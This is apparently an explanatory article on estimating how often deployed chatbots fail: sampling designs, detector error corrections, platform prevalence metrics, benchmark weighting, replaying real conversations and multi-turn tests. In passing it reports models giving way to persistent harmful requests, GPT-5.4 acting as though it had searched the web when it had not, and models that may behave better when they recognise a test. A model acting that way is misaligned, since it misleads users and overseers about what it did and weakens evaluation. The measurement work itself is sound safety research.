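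YouTube has used this method for years to estimate what share of views go to videos that break its rules. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for, Barnett (2021) tested the method on an invented population with a true rate of 0.2%. With 4,000 views sampled a day, using four risk groups and a fifth for videos without a score gave a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for simple random sampling. Splitting the four scored groups into eight only reduced the figure to 0.052, so a handful of groups is probably enough. YouTube also uses the previous 90 days of results to recalculate each day how many views to sample from each group. If the classifier's risk scores go out of date, reviewers will then label more views from the groups where violations are turning up.

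Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set that chance in proportion to an item's views multiplied by a risk score, then divide each sampled item by its chance of selection when they compute the rate. The score never serves as a label. A poor score therefore widens the interval without biasing the estimate, provided that every item has some chance of being drawn, and Pinterest adds a small constant to every score to guarantee this. (Researchers who look for rare failures by sampling a model's outputs use the same reweighting, under the name importance sampling.)

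### What a good detector does to a rare count

Even with the best allocation, human reviewers can't label enough conversations to track a rate of one in 10,000 from week to week, so developers have a detector label most of them. The detector's specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, then matters as well as its precision and recall.

Take a detector with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, and suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a case. A million conversations contain 100 cases, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 non-cases, which is about 1,000 conversations. Only 90 of 1,090 flagged conversations are real cases, a precision of about 8%, and the flagged rate is eleven times the true rate. The same detector does very different things at other prevalences:

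| True prevalence | Real cases flagged per million | Non-cases flagged per million | Precision | Flagged rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 | 99% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 101 |

The detector's 99% precision on a test set in which a tenth of conversations are cases does not carry over to live traffic.

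In the second row, the flagged rate is almost exactly right because the misses and false alarms cancel out. Errors also partly cancelled out in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a grading model made 8 false positives and 16 misses but the measured rate shifted by only 4 percentage points. Researchers can use such a detector to estimate a rate at that prevalence, but not to judge individual items.

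In a footnote to its figures on users in distress, OpenAI compares its detector to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in the same share of messages, 0.01%. The post doesn't give the detector's recall or specificity. If 0.01% is the raw share of messages flagged, specificity must be at least 99.99%, because otherwise false positives alone would exceed that share. But even at 99.99%, nearly every flag could be false. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

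Specificity matters much more than recall for estimating a low rate. In the example with one case in 10,000, perfect recall would raise the flagged count from 1,090 to 1,100 per million, slightly further from the true count of 100. Raising specificity to 99.99% would cut it to 190. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the instructions for Pinterest's labelling model to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum. A developer who uses flags to offer people a crisis line has the opposite priority, because missing someone does more harm than making an unneeded offer. If the developer also uses those flags to estimate the rate, the estimate will probably be too high.

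### Correcting the flagged rate

If recall and specificity are known, the bias is easy to remove. The flagged rate is the sum of the real cases that the detector catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

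In the example, the flagged rate is 0.109%, so the corrected rate is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for language models that grade other models' answers. It recommends estimating recall and specificity from human-labelled examples.

That last step can fail for rare events because an error of only 0.05 percentage points in the assumed specificity can ruin the estimate. Suppose the developer believes the detector's specificity is 99.9%, but it is actually 99.95%. The flagged rate is then 0.059%, and the correction returns an impossible prevalence of −0.046%. If the true specificity is 99.85%, the correction returns 0.066%, more than six times the true prevalence. Reviewers would have to label about 380,000 non-cases to know the specificity to within 0.01 percentage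 points, and even that margin is as large as the prevalence itself.

Negative estimates appear in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to one set of film recommendations, with specificity estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero. A reader may take that zero to mean that there were no cases, when it only means that there were fewer flags than assumed false alarms.

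The correction fails when the detector flags nothing, because no formula can recover a rate from zero flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, using program-generated test conversations. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the check's recall at 13%.

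The cause was partly that the check deciding whether a conversation passed never used the grading model's notes. The model had detected many of the problems, and in one batch it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. A developer should therefore measure the recall of the whole pipeline, up to the reported number. The study was small, and a company conducted it on its own product. Its recall figures are also rough. In another batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which gives a Wilson interval of 6% to 55%.

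Using the same error rates for two models is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested grading models on two small models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, the denominator of the correction (recall plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. With shared error rates, the corrected comparison could rank the worse model first with high confidence. In some of his simulations, the corrected results were worse than the raw ones.

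The same thing could easily happen after a chatbot update. Suppose a new version writes more warmly, and the detector's false alarms rise from 0.1% to 0.15% of conversations while the true prevalence stays at 0.01%. The raw flagged rate rises by 46%. If the developer corrects it with the old specificity, the estimated prevalence rises more than sixfold.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

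Another approach avoids estimating recall and specificity separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large sample labelled only by machine with a small one that humans have also labelled. The method measures the machine's average error on the small sample and subtracts it from the machine's result on the large one. For example, if a detector flags 13.5% of a million conversations, and its rate on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations is 3.5 percentage points higher than the human reviewers' rate, the estimate is 10%.

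In general the estimate is

λ × (machine rate in the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) in the small sample,

where λ sets how much the machine labels count. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. It does require that the small sample comes from the same traffic as the large one. A test set that someone collected for its difficulty won't do.

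How much this helps depends on how common the failure is. In the example with a 10% rate, suppose the detector has 90% recall and 95% specificity. The 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. With the best λ, about 0.65, the margin falls to 1.2 points, which would take 2,250 human labels without the detector.

When only one conversation in 10,000 is a case, the gain from using the detector almost disappears. With 10,000 random human labels and the detector from the table above, λ = 1 gives a standard error about three times larger than the human labels alone would, because the few human-labelled conversations that the detector wrongly flagged add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) points out this weakness in the original method and chooses λ from the data to avoid it. Here the best λ is about 0.08, which reduces the standard error by only 4%.

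A better use of the detector is to choose which conversations people read. Flagged conversations become one stratum and unflagged ones the other. With the same 10,000 labels, the best allocation assigns about 870 to flagged conversations, and the standard error falls from 100% of the true rate to about 35%. Those 870 labels put the detector's precision at roughly 8%, give or take two points, which also gives an estimate of how many cases it catches.

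The cases the detector misses are still a problem, because only one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is a case. Reviewers who read about 9,130 of these conversations will find no cases in about nine samples out of ten, and their estimate will be 0.009%, slightly too low. In the tenth sample they will find one, which more than doubles the estimate. Finding no cases in a sample of that size can't exclude a rate of 0.03% among unflagged conversations, which would mean that the detector catches less than a quarter of all cases. When a harm is rare, a developer can learn how often its flags are right by reviewing few conversations, but can hardly ever learn how much of the harm the detector catches. Published rates based on checks of flagged conversations are therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

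All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but the clinicians who rated chatbot answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. People also tend to miss rare things because they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) described this prevalence effect and tested remedies on a medical image labelling platform. They kept abnormal cells at 20% of the unlabelled images and varied their share in the practice images that gave labellers feedback. They advise raising the share of positives in the feedback and asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no. The effect is presumably much stronger at one case in 10,000 than at 20%, which is another reason to give reviewers a mixture with plenty of likely cases. Reviewers should also not see the detector's verdict. The labelling form in *Do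 LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards the machine's.

### Four detectors on the same conversations

The choice of detector can change a published rate by a factor of ten. Akpinar and colleagues compared four ways of detecting the eight worrying behaviours they studied: a simple linear classifier, a small neural network, a large language model used as a judge, and a two-stage cascade of the linear classifier and the judge. To keep costs down, they ran all four on a random sample of complete English conversations from WildChat, which holds 529,428 conversations with older OpenAI models. The sample contained 10,066 responses, and the rates are shares of responses, not conversations.

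| Detector | Precision on test set | Recall on test set | WildChat responses flagged | DelusionEval responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 76% | 74% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Small neural network | 80% | 71% | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Language model as judge | 80% | 78% | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 1.5% | 14.9% |

The four detectors perform similarly on the test set. On WildChat, the two simple detectors flagged claims of emotion or consciousness in about 1.5% to 2.1% of responses, while the cascade flagged no single behaviour in more than 0.2%. At 2.5 billion responses a day, 2% is 50 million and 0.2% is 5 million. Positive examples are rarer in ordinary conversations than in the test set, so most of the difference is probably false alarms from the simple detectors. Akpinar and colleagues cannot confirm this because nobody labelled a representative sample of WildChat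 responses, and they say their design does not allow estimates of recall or prevalence.

The paper's WildChat totals, 1.5% for the cascade and 0.4% for the judge, may have been swapped. The cascade flags a response only if the judge also flags it, so its total should not be much higher than the judge's. In DelusionEval, whose conversations show delusion-linked behaviour, the totals are in the expected order. The WildChat figures for single behaviours are also consistent with a swap, since eight behaviours at no more than 0.2% each could reach 1.5% only if nearly all were at the maximum and almost never overlapped.

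The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. The researchers labelled 100 flagged items, without knowing which detector had flagged them, and weighted the results to match the full set of flags. Precision was 76% for the cascade and 38% for the linear classifier, although the intervals are wide with so few labels. The judge flagged claims to have a body in 26.7% of responses, but 77% of those contained role-play stage directions between asterisks, such as a hug. Whether these count as claiming a body is a question of definition, and the answer determines whether the behaviour is rare or appears in about a quarter of replies.

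### Which conversations reach the sample

Every method so far starts from a pool of conversations, and a failure that never enters the pool can't be corrected for afterwards.

| Source of conversations | Can it give a population rate? | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | Yes | Very rare ones, and patterns spread over one person's conversations |
| Ratings from users | No | Ones that users like or don't notice |
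| Reports from users | No | Ones that users wanted, or are ashamed of |
| Traffic that passed a screen | Only if some rejected traffic is checked too | Ones that look harmless to the screen |
| Donated or posted logs | No | Those of everyone who would not share |

Ratings are an especially poor guide to flattery, because people who enjoy hearing that their bad plan is brilliant have no reason to complain. Ratings also make trends hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying patterns rose over a year of rated conversations, but caution that the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

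User reports have similar gaps. Dobi and colleagues note that people seldom report content they went looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. On Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports are likely to miss more harm on a chatbot than on a social network, where a stranger may come across a harmful post and report it. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may believe it.

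Screening saves money in the same way as stratified sampling, but it usually gives rejected conversations no chance of selection. The screen that Sharma and colleagues used keeps almost 90% of relevant conversations. Dividing the final count by 0.9 would correct the total only if the missed conversations resembled the ones kept, and those that a quick classifier misses are probably more subtle. Reviewing a small random sample of the rejected conversations, with a correspondingly large weight, would cost little and remove the need for that assumption.

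Donated logs can show things that no company would publish, and outside researchers often have nothing else. But the logs can't show how common a harm is, because the total number of conversations they were drawn from is unknown. The Replika collection holds 2,123 excerpts that 1,038 people chose to post, perhaps because they were funny or alarming. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, but its users agreed to share their data in return for free access, and its curators filtered out toxic messages and personal information. That filtering is sensible for a public dataset, but it probably removes some of the conversations that matter most to a study of harm.

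A random sample of traffic is the only one of the five that yields a population rate directly, but it misses harm that builds up over many conversations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for reassurance about the same fear in 30 separate conversations in a month. Each answer is kind and reasonable, but together they feed a compulsion. If a developer samples one conversation in 1,000, this person has a 3% chance of appearing in the sample and a 0.04% chance of appearing twice. A reviewer will almost never see the pattern, however good the labels are. Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million conversations, but for privacy reasons they could only examine each one by itself.

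To catch such patterns, a developer would have to sample people and read everything each of them wrote over some weeks. That intrudes more on privacy, and it brings back the clustering problem, because 10,000 conversations from 100 people provide little information about a rare failure. Automatic detectors may also miss these patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that their grading model was better at detecting problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that required comparing several turns, such as an order that no longer matched the customer's request. Their conversations had only five to nine turns, whereas these patterns can develop over months.

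### Counting views on social media

Social networks faced the same measurement problem about a decade earlier. They first published how many posts they had removed, a number that goes up both when moderation improves and when there is more to remove. They later adopted the share of *views* that go to content that breaks the rules, so a violating video with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate, and Meta calls its version prevalence.

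YouTube began tracking the rate in 2017, and it was 0.63% to 0.72% in the fourth quarter of that year, according to NZ Herald. When the company first published the figure, it was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Barnett's table for early 2021 shows 0.18% with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, a level of precision that required hundreds of thousands of human labels a quarter. YouTube would not give the total number of such views, saying that a percentage put the problem in context. A percentage does provide context, but it can't show whether the total is growing.

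These rates depend on the rules as well as the content. Google's *Transparency Report* says the rate will rise if YouTube bans something new. A stricter policy on online gambling in early 2025 caused a slight increase, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Changes in labelling have repeatedly shifted Meta's measured rates of harmful content. Better training for labellers raised the measured share of violent content on Facebook in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement, with "no actual increase in views". Measured nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also attributed to reviewer training and new review procedures. That increase of about half, with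 no known change in what people saw, is larger than most of the real changes Meta reports. Relabelling an old sample under the new procedure would show how much of a jump is real. When Pinterest's figures move unexpectedly, its team reruns the labelling model on the same items and sends the items that most affect the figure to experts before accepting the change.

Both companies still publish their measures, though Meta went from four reports a year to two in 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 and violent content at 0.20–0.21%. Platforms are also automating the labelling. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Pinterest has used a language model to label its samples daily for over a year, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review and about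 15 times as fast. Cheap labels make daily figures possible, but they introduce all the detector errors described above. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once estimated false positives reach about a tenth of the measured level.

A chatbot developer could use most of this approach, sampling responses instead of views. A social network can label a popular video once and apply that label to a million views. The developer could rarely reuse labels this way, because nearly every chatbot response is new and is seen by one reader.

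The other weakness of the precedent is that an average over all views can stay flat while a small group suffers badly. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats and abuse aimed at US lawmakers had risen after Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta replied, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both statements could be true, because lawmakers number a few hundred among billions of users, and the abuse they receive could multiply without noticeably changing a rate computed over everybody's views. Dobi and colleagues design their sample so that the same labels give a separate rate for each country, part of the site or age of content. A developer could do the same for groups of users, such as teenagers or people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, as long as it decides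 in advance to record which users belong to each group and samples enough conversations from each.

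## What tests on fixed prompts show before release

A developer can't sample live conversations until people are using a system, so before release it relies mostly on safety benchmarks. In these offline evaluations, a grader (often another language model) labels the new model's answer to each prompt as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share of answers labeled unsafe.

The failure rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how often the model will fail in use, partly because designers pick hard prompts. They also tend to weight every category of harm equally, so 100 prompts about weapons count as much as 100 about harassment, even if people send far more messages of one kind than the other. The model usually answers each prompt only once, so a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in 50 will pass 98% of the time. Only repeated sampling can measure a prompt's elicitation probability,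 its chance of drawing a harmful answer.

The review of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues suggests that these limits are common. Only 36 of the benchmarks grade severity, and in 79% the main or only result is the proportion of answers that pass or fail. About 81% cover only risks that the designers defined in advance, while two are designed to find unforeseen failures. About two thirds test a single exchange, and only a third specify which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as rough. Even so, a model could do well on nearly all of these tests and still fail in a way no designer had imagined, or only in the tenth message of a conversation.

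### Weighting failures by what people ask

To correct for the equal weighting of categories, Yu and colleagues multiply each failure rate by how often people send that kind of query:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category.

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the query shares from WildChat.

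| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Queries answered, per million of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The last two rows are recomputed because the results in the paper's main table don't follow from the formula. The two refusal rates appear to be swapped in that table, so the figures here use the rates from the paper's appendix, which gives them the other way round. With the main table's rates, the formula gives frequencies of about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, or 1,500 and 9,000 per million. The frequency is much higher for sexual content than for violence with either set of rates.

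The model and WildChat are both old, so the method matters more than the numbers. The failure rates of the four categories differ by a factor of nine on the benchmark and by a factor of about 1,000 after weighting, with sexual content making up 90% of the weighted total. A developer trying to minimise that total would work on sexual content and ignore self-harm. Whether that is sensible depends on severity, which the formula leaves out. The two categories would count equally if a failure on self-harm were about 1,000 times as bad as one on sexual content.

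Changing the category weights can change the models' overall ranking, but not their ranking within a category. Claude 3 Opus ranks third among the 20 models in the appendix if the four categories are weighted equally. It ranks fifth if they are weighted by their share of queries, because it refuses fewer sexual requests than some models that do worse on hate or violence.

The estimate for sexual content, like the earlier one for crisis conversations, is probably too high because real queries differ from the benchmark's prompts. AIR 2024 consists of requests that a model should refuse, but a model could presumably answer some of the 5.93% of WildChat queries with sexual content properly.

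Refusal is a poor proxy for safety. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, yet a person who writes about suicidal thoughts needs a supportive reply and may be worse off after a refusal. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be harmless. OpenAI instead tests whether the answer contains something its policies forbid, but graders make mistakes about that too. On one hard test, the measured failure rate for hate rose from 5.7% with GPT-5.4 to 13.2% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the GPT-5.5 score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

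### Three measurements of one update

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress and measured the change in three ways. An automated grader scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each of three domains. OpenAI also estimated how responses changed in production traffic, and clinicians rated about 1,800 responses.

| Domain | Undesired responses on the hard test | Reduction on the hard test | Reduction in production traffic | Reduction in clinicians' ratings |
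|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The first two methods compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier model, so their figures measure a different change. But the different baseline alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the clinicians had applied the grader's standard to the same mental health conversations, the new model would have failed 8% of the time. A 39% reduction would then mean that GPT-4o failed 13% of the time, while its successor, the August version of GPT-5, failed 73% of the time. The clinicians more likely saw different conversations or judged them differently. OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and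 to define a good response, so some of the gain on the automated test may come from following those guidelines more closely in ways that clinicians would value less.

The way OpenAI built the hard tests also favours the new model. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built them around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two equally good models each always fail on a particular 10% of conversations, and the two sets of failures are independent. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one 10% of the time, which would look like a 90% improvement even though the new model is no better. Real models share many failures, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

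The scores are consistent with some effect of this kind. Failure rates fell most on the new tests, which cover mental health and emotional reliance. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, they fell from 12.6% to 6.7% (a 47% reduction) and from 19.5% to 11.0% (44%). The update may simply have helped more in the new domains, which it was designed to address, and we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

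The production figures come closest to what users experienced, but for self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction to additional safeguards as well as the new model. It also gives only relative reductions. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania make up 0.01% of traffic, or 250,000 a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. A 65% reduction would prevent about 8,100 bad answers a day if ChatGPT had answered 5% of these messages badly before the update, but about 810 if it had answered 0.5% badly. OpenAI must have estimated the rates before and after the update to calculate the reduction, and publishing both would let outsiders work out how many people still get a bad answer.

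### Safety later in a conversation

A model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply if the user persists. Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, using three open-weight models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automated classifier labelled every reply.

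The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% on the first turn to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st. First-turn scores also predicted poorly which model would remain safest. On the weapons request, all three models started at 100% and ended at 36%, 38% and 44%. On the medical request, the model with the best first-turn score finished second.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of safety, because each seems to rest on only 20 replies, two from each of ten runs. By the rule of three, 20 safe replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. The later decline is much too large to be a sampling accident, since it appears across 2,500 long conversations for each model and request. Its cause is less clear. The replies kept getting worse even as the simulated user's messages became milder, so the model's own earlier concessions may have contributed. Salmani and Lewis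 did not isolate that effect or check the classifier against human reviewers.

These figures are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because few users repeat a forbidden request 50 times. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that about 67% of conversations in a sample of WildChat had two user messages or fewer. OpenAI reports a much better result on its own hard test of long conversations, with its latest models staying over 95% reliable. That doesn't contradict the earlier figures, since the models, requests and graders all differ. But a developer that tests only first replies has no evidence about the people who talk to a chatbot for hours, and harm that builds with repetition would fall mostly on them.

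### Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can test a model on prompts that people actually sent instead of choosing its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of failure, and a grader labels each reply for every known kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast of the failure rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by having the same grader label the model's real replies.

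The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eight of them show how far apart a hard test and live use can be. The figures are for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failure rate on the hard test | Forecast from replay, per 100,000 replies | Rate after release, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
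| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

No single factor converts the hard test's failure rates into live rates, because the test rate is about 60 times the live rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence. GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content in the test, but in live use its failures on sexual content were eight times as common as those on graphic violence. On non-violent wrongdoing, it passed the whole test but failed about once in 9,000 live replies.

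The replay forecasts were much closer. Across all the versions, their median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Replay also better predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. In the 13 cases that had hard-test results and a live rate that changed by at least half, replay got the direction right 12 times and the hard tests seven times. These cases come from the same nine categories over three releases, so they are not independent.

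The assumption that nothing will change is harder to beat. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the results don't support the hypothesis. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

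Replay did better than hard tests in six of nine categories, but the team corrected the test-based estimates after seeing the outcomes and does not treat this result as confirmatory. The final forecasts were not made entirely before release, because the team improved its method after GPT-5.4 came out. It then finalised the forecasts before looking at the live data.

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for a failure OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the live rates. Most of the large errors appeared there too, so they came from differences between the test setup and the live product. The team estimates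 that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when no test existed for it. The automated audit would have found it before that release, but a fixed set of prompts for known risks could easily have missed it.

A forecast can match the live rate even when both are too high, because the same grader produces both and its false alarms raise them similarly. A false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 would account for more than half of the live self-harm rate, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

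The sample also excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data, business customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects. Each replay produces only one reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. If the new model gradually gives way to persistent users, the replay won't include the concessions it would have made earlier. The team found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but only in preliminary experiments.

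Replay has another advantage if models behave better when they recognise a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of cases from several conventional benchmarks. OpenAI draws many of its hard tests from production traffic, so models probably recognise those less often than invented scenarios.

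Replay is harder for agents, because the new model may run commands or open files that the old one didn't, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the team had another language model simulate the results of such actions. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and past results, the simulations were so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

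OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 estimate rates of forbidden content on both representative traffic and hard prompts, and the GPT-5.6 card uses replay to forecast changes in those rates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. That result covers use by OpenAI's own staff, so it doesn't show how the model will behave with the public.

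Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. Sheahan and Carroll, who tested more models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a release made a particular failure slightly more common. For six kinds of failure linked to agents, such as lying about the results of a tool, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, presumably because WildChat contains few such conversations.

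### Why developers still need hard tests

Random traffic contains so few failures that even a large improvement can go undetected. Suppose an update cuts a failure rate from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 replies. A developer would need about 940,000 random replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the same update cut failures on a hard test from 20% to 10%, about 200 prompts would be enough. OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations each for three of the four GPT-5 versions. At these rates, a sample of that size would contain about ten failures before the update and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

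A hard test is useful only while models still fail some of its prompts. OpenAI decided to phase out an older test because its models passed it almost perfectly, so it no longer showed whether a new model was better. The same problem explains three of the hard tests' six mistakes about direction. All three were in extremism, where no version failed any prompt, although the live rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Outside extremism, the hard tests were right in seven cases out of ten.

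A developer can also estimate live rates from hard-test scores by comparing the two for earlier models. Williams and colleagues fitted this relationship for each category using three older versions of GPT-5, then used it to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. For harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, the prediction was closer to the live rate than the replay forecast was. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed the whole test, the predicted rate was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 11.4. The method is fragile because it was fitted to only three earlier models, but it takes little work and improves with each release.

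Hard tests can also find very rare and severe failures that replay cannot. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that threshold would still happen 12,500 times a day. A hard test can show that such a failure is possible, but to estimate its rate the developer would also need to know how often people send the prompts that trigger it.

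## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Researchers have adapted statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a system fails in ways that an ordinary test would miss. Some estimate the rate of a one-in-10,000 failure from a few hundred answers, and others use about a thousand prompts to forecast how a model will behave on the worst of 90,000.

### Ten thousand answers to one prompt

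Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around their safeguards. They first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary randomness, and a grading model labelled them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
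|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

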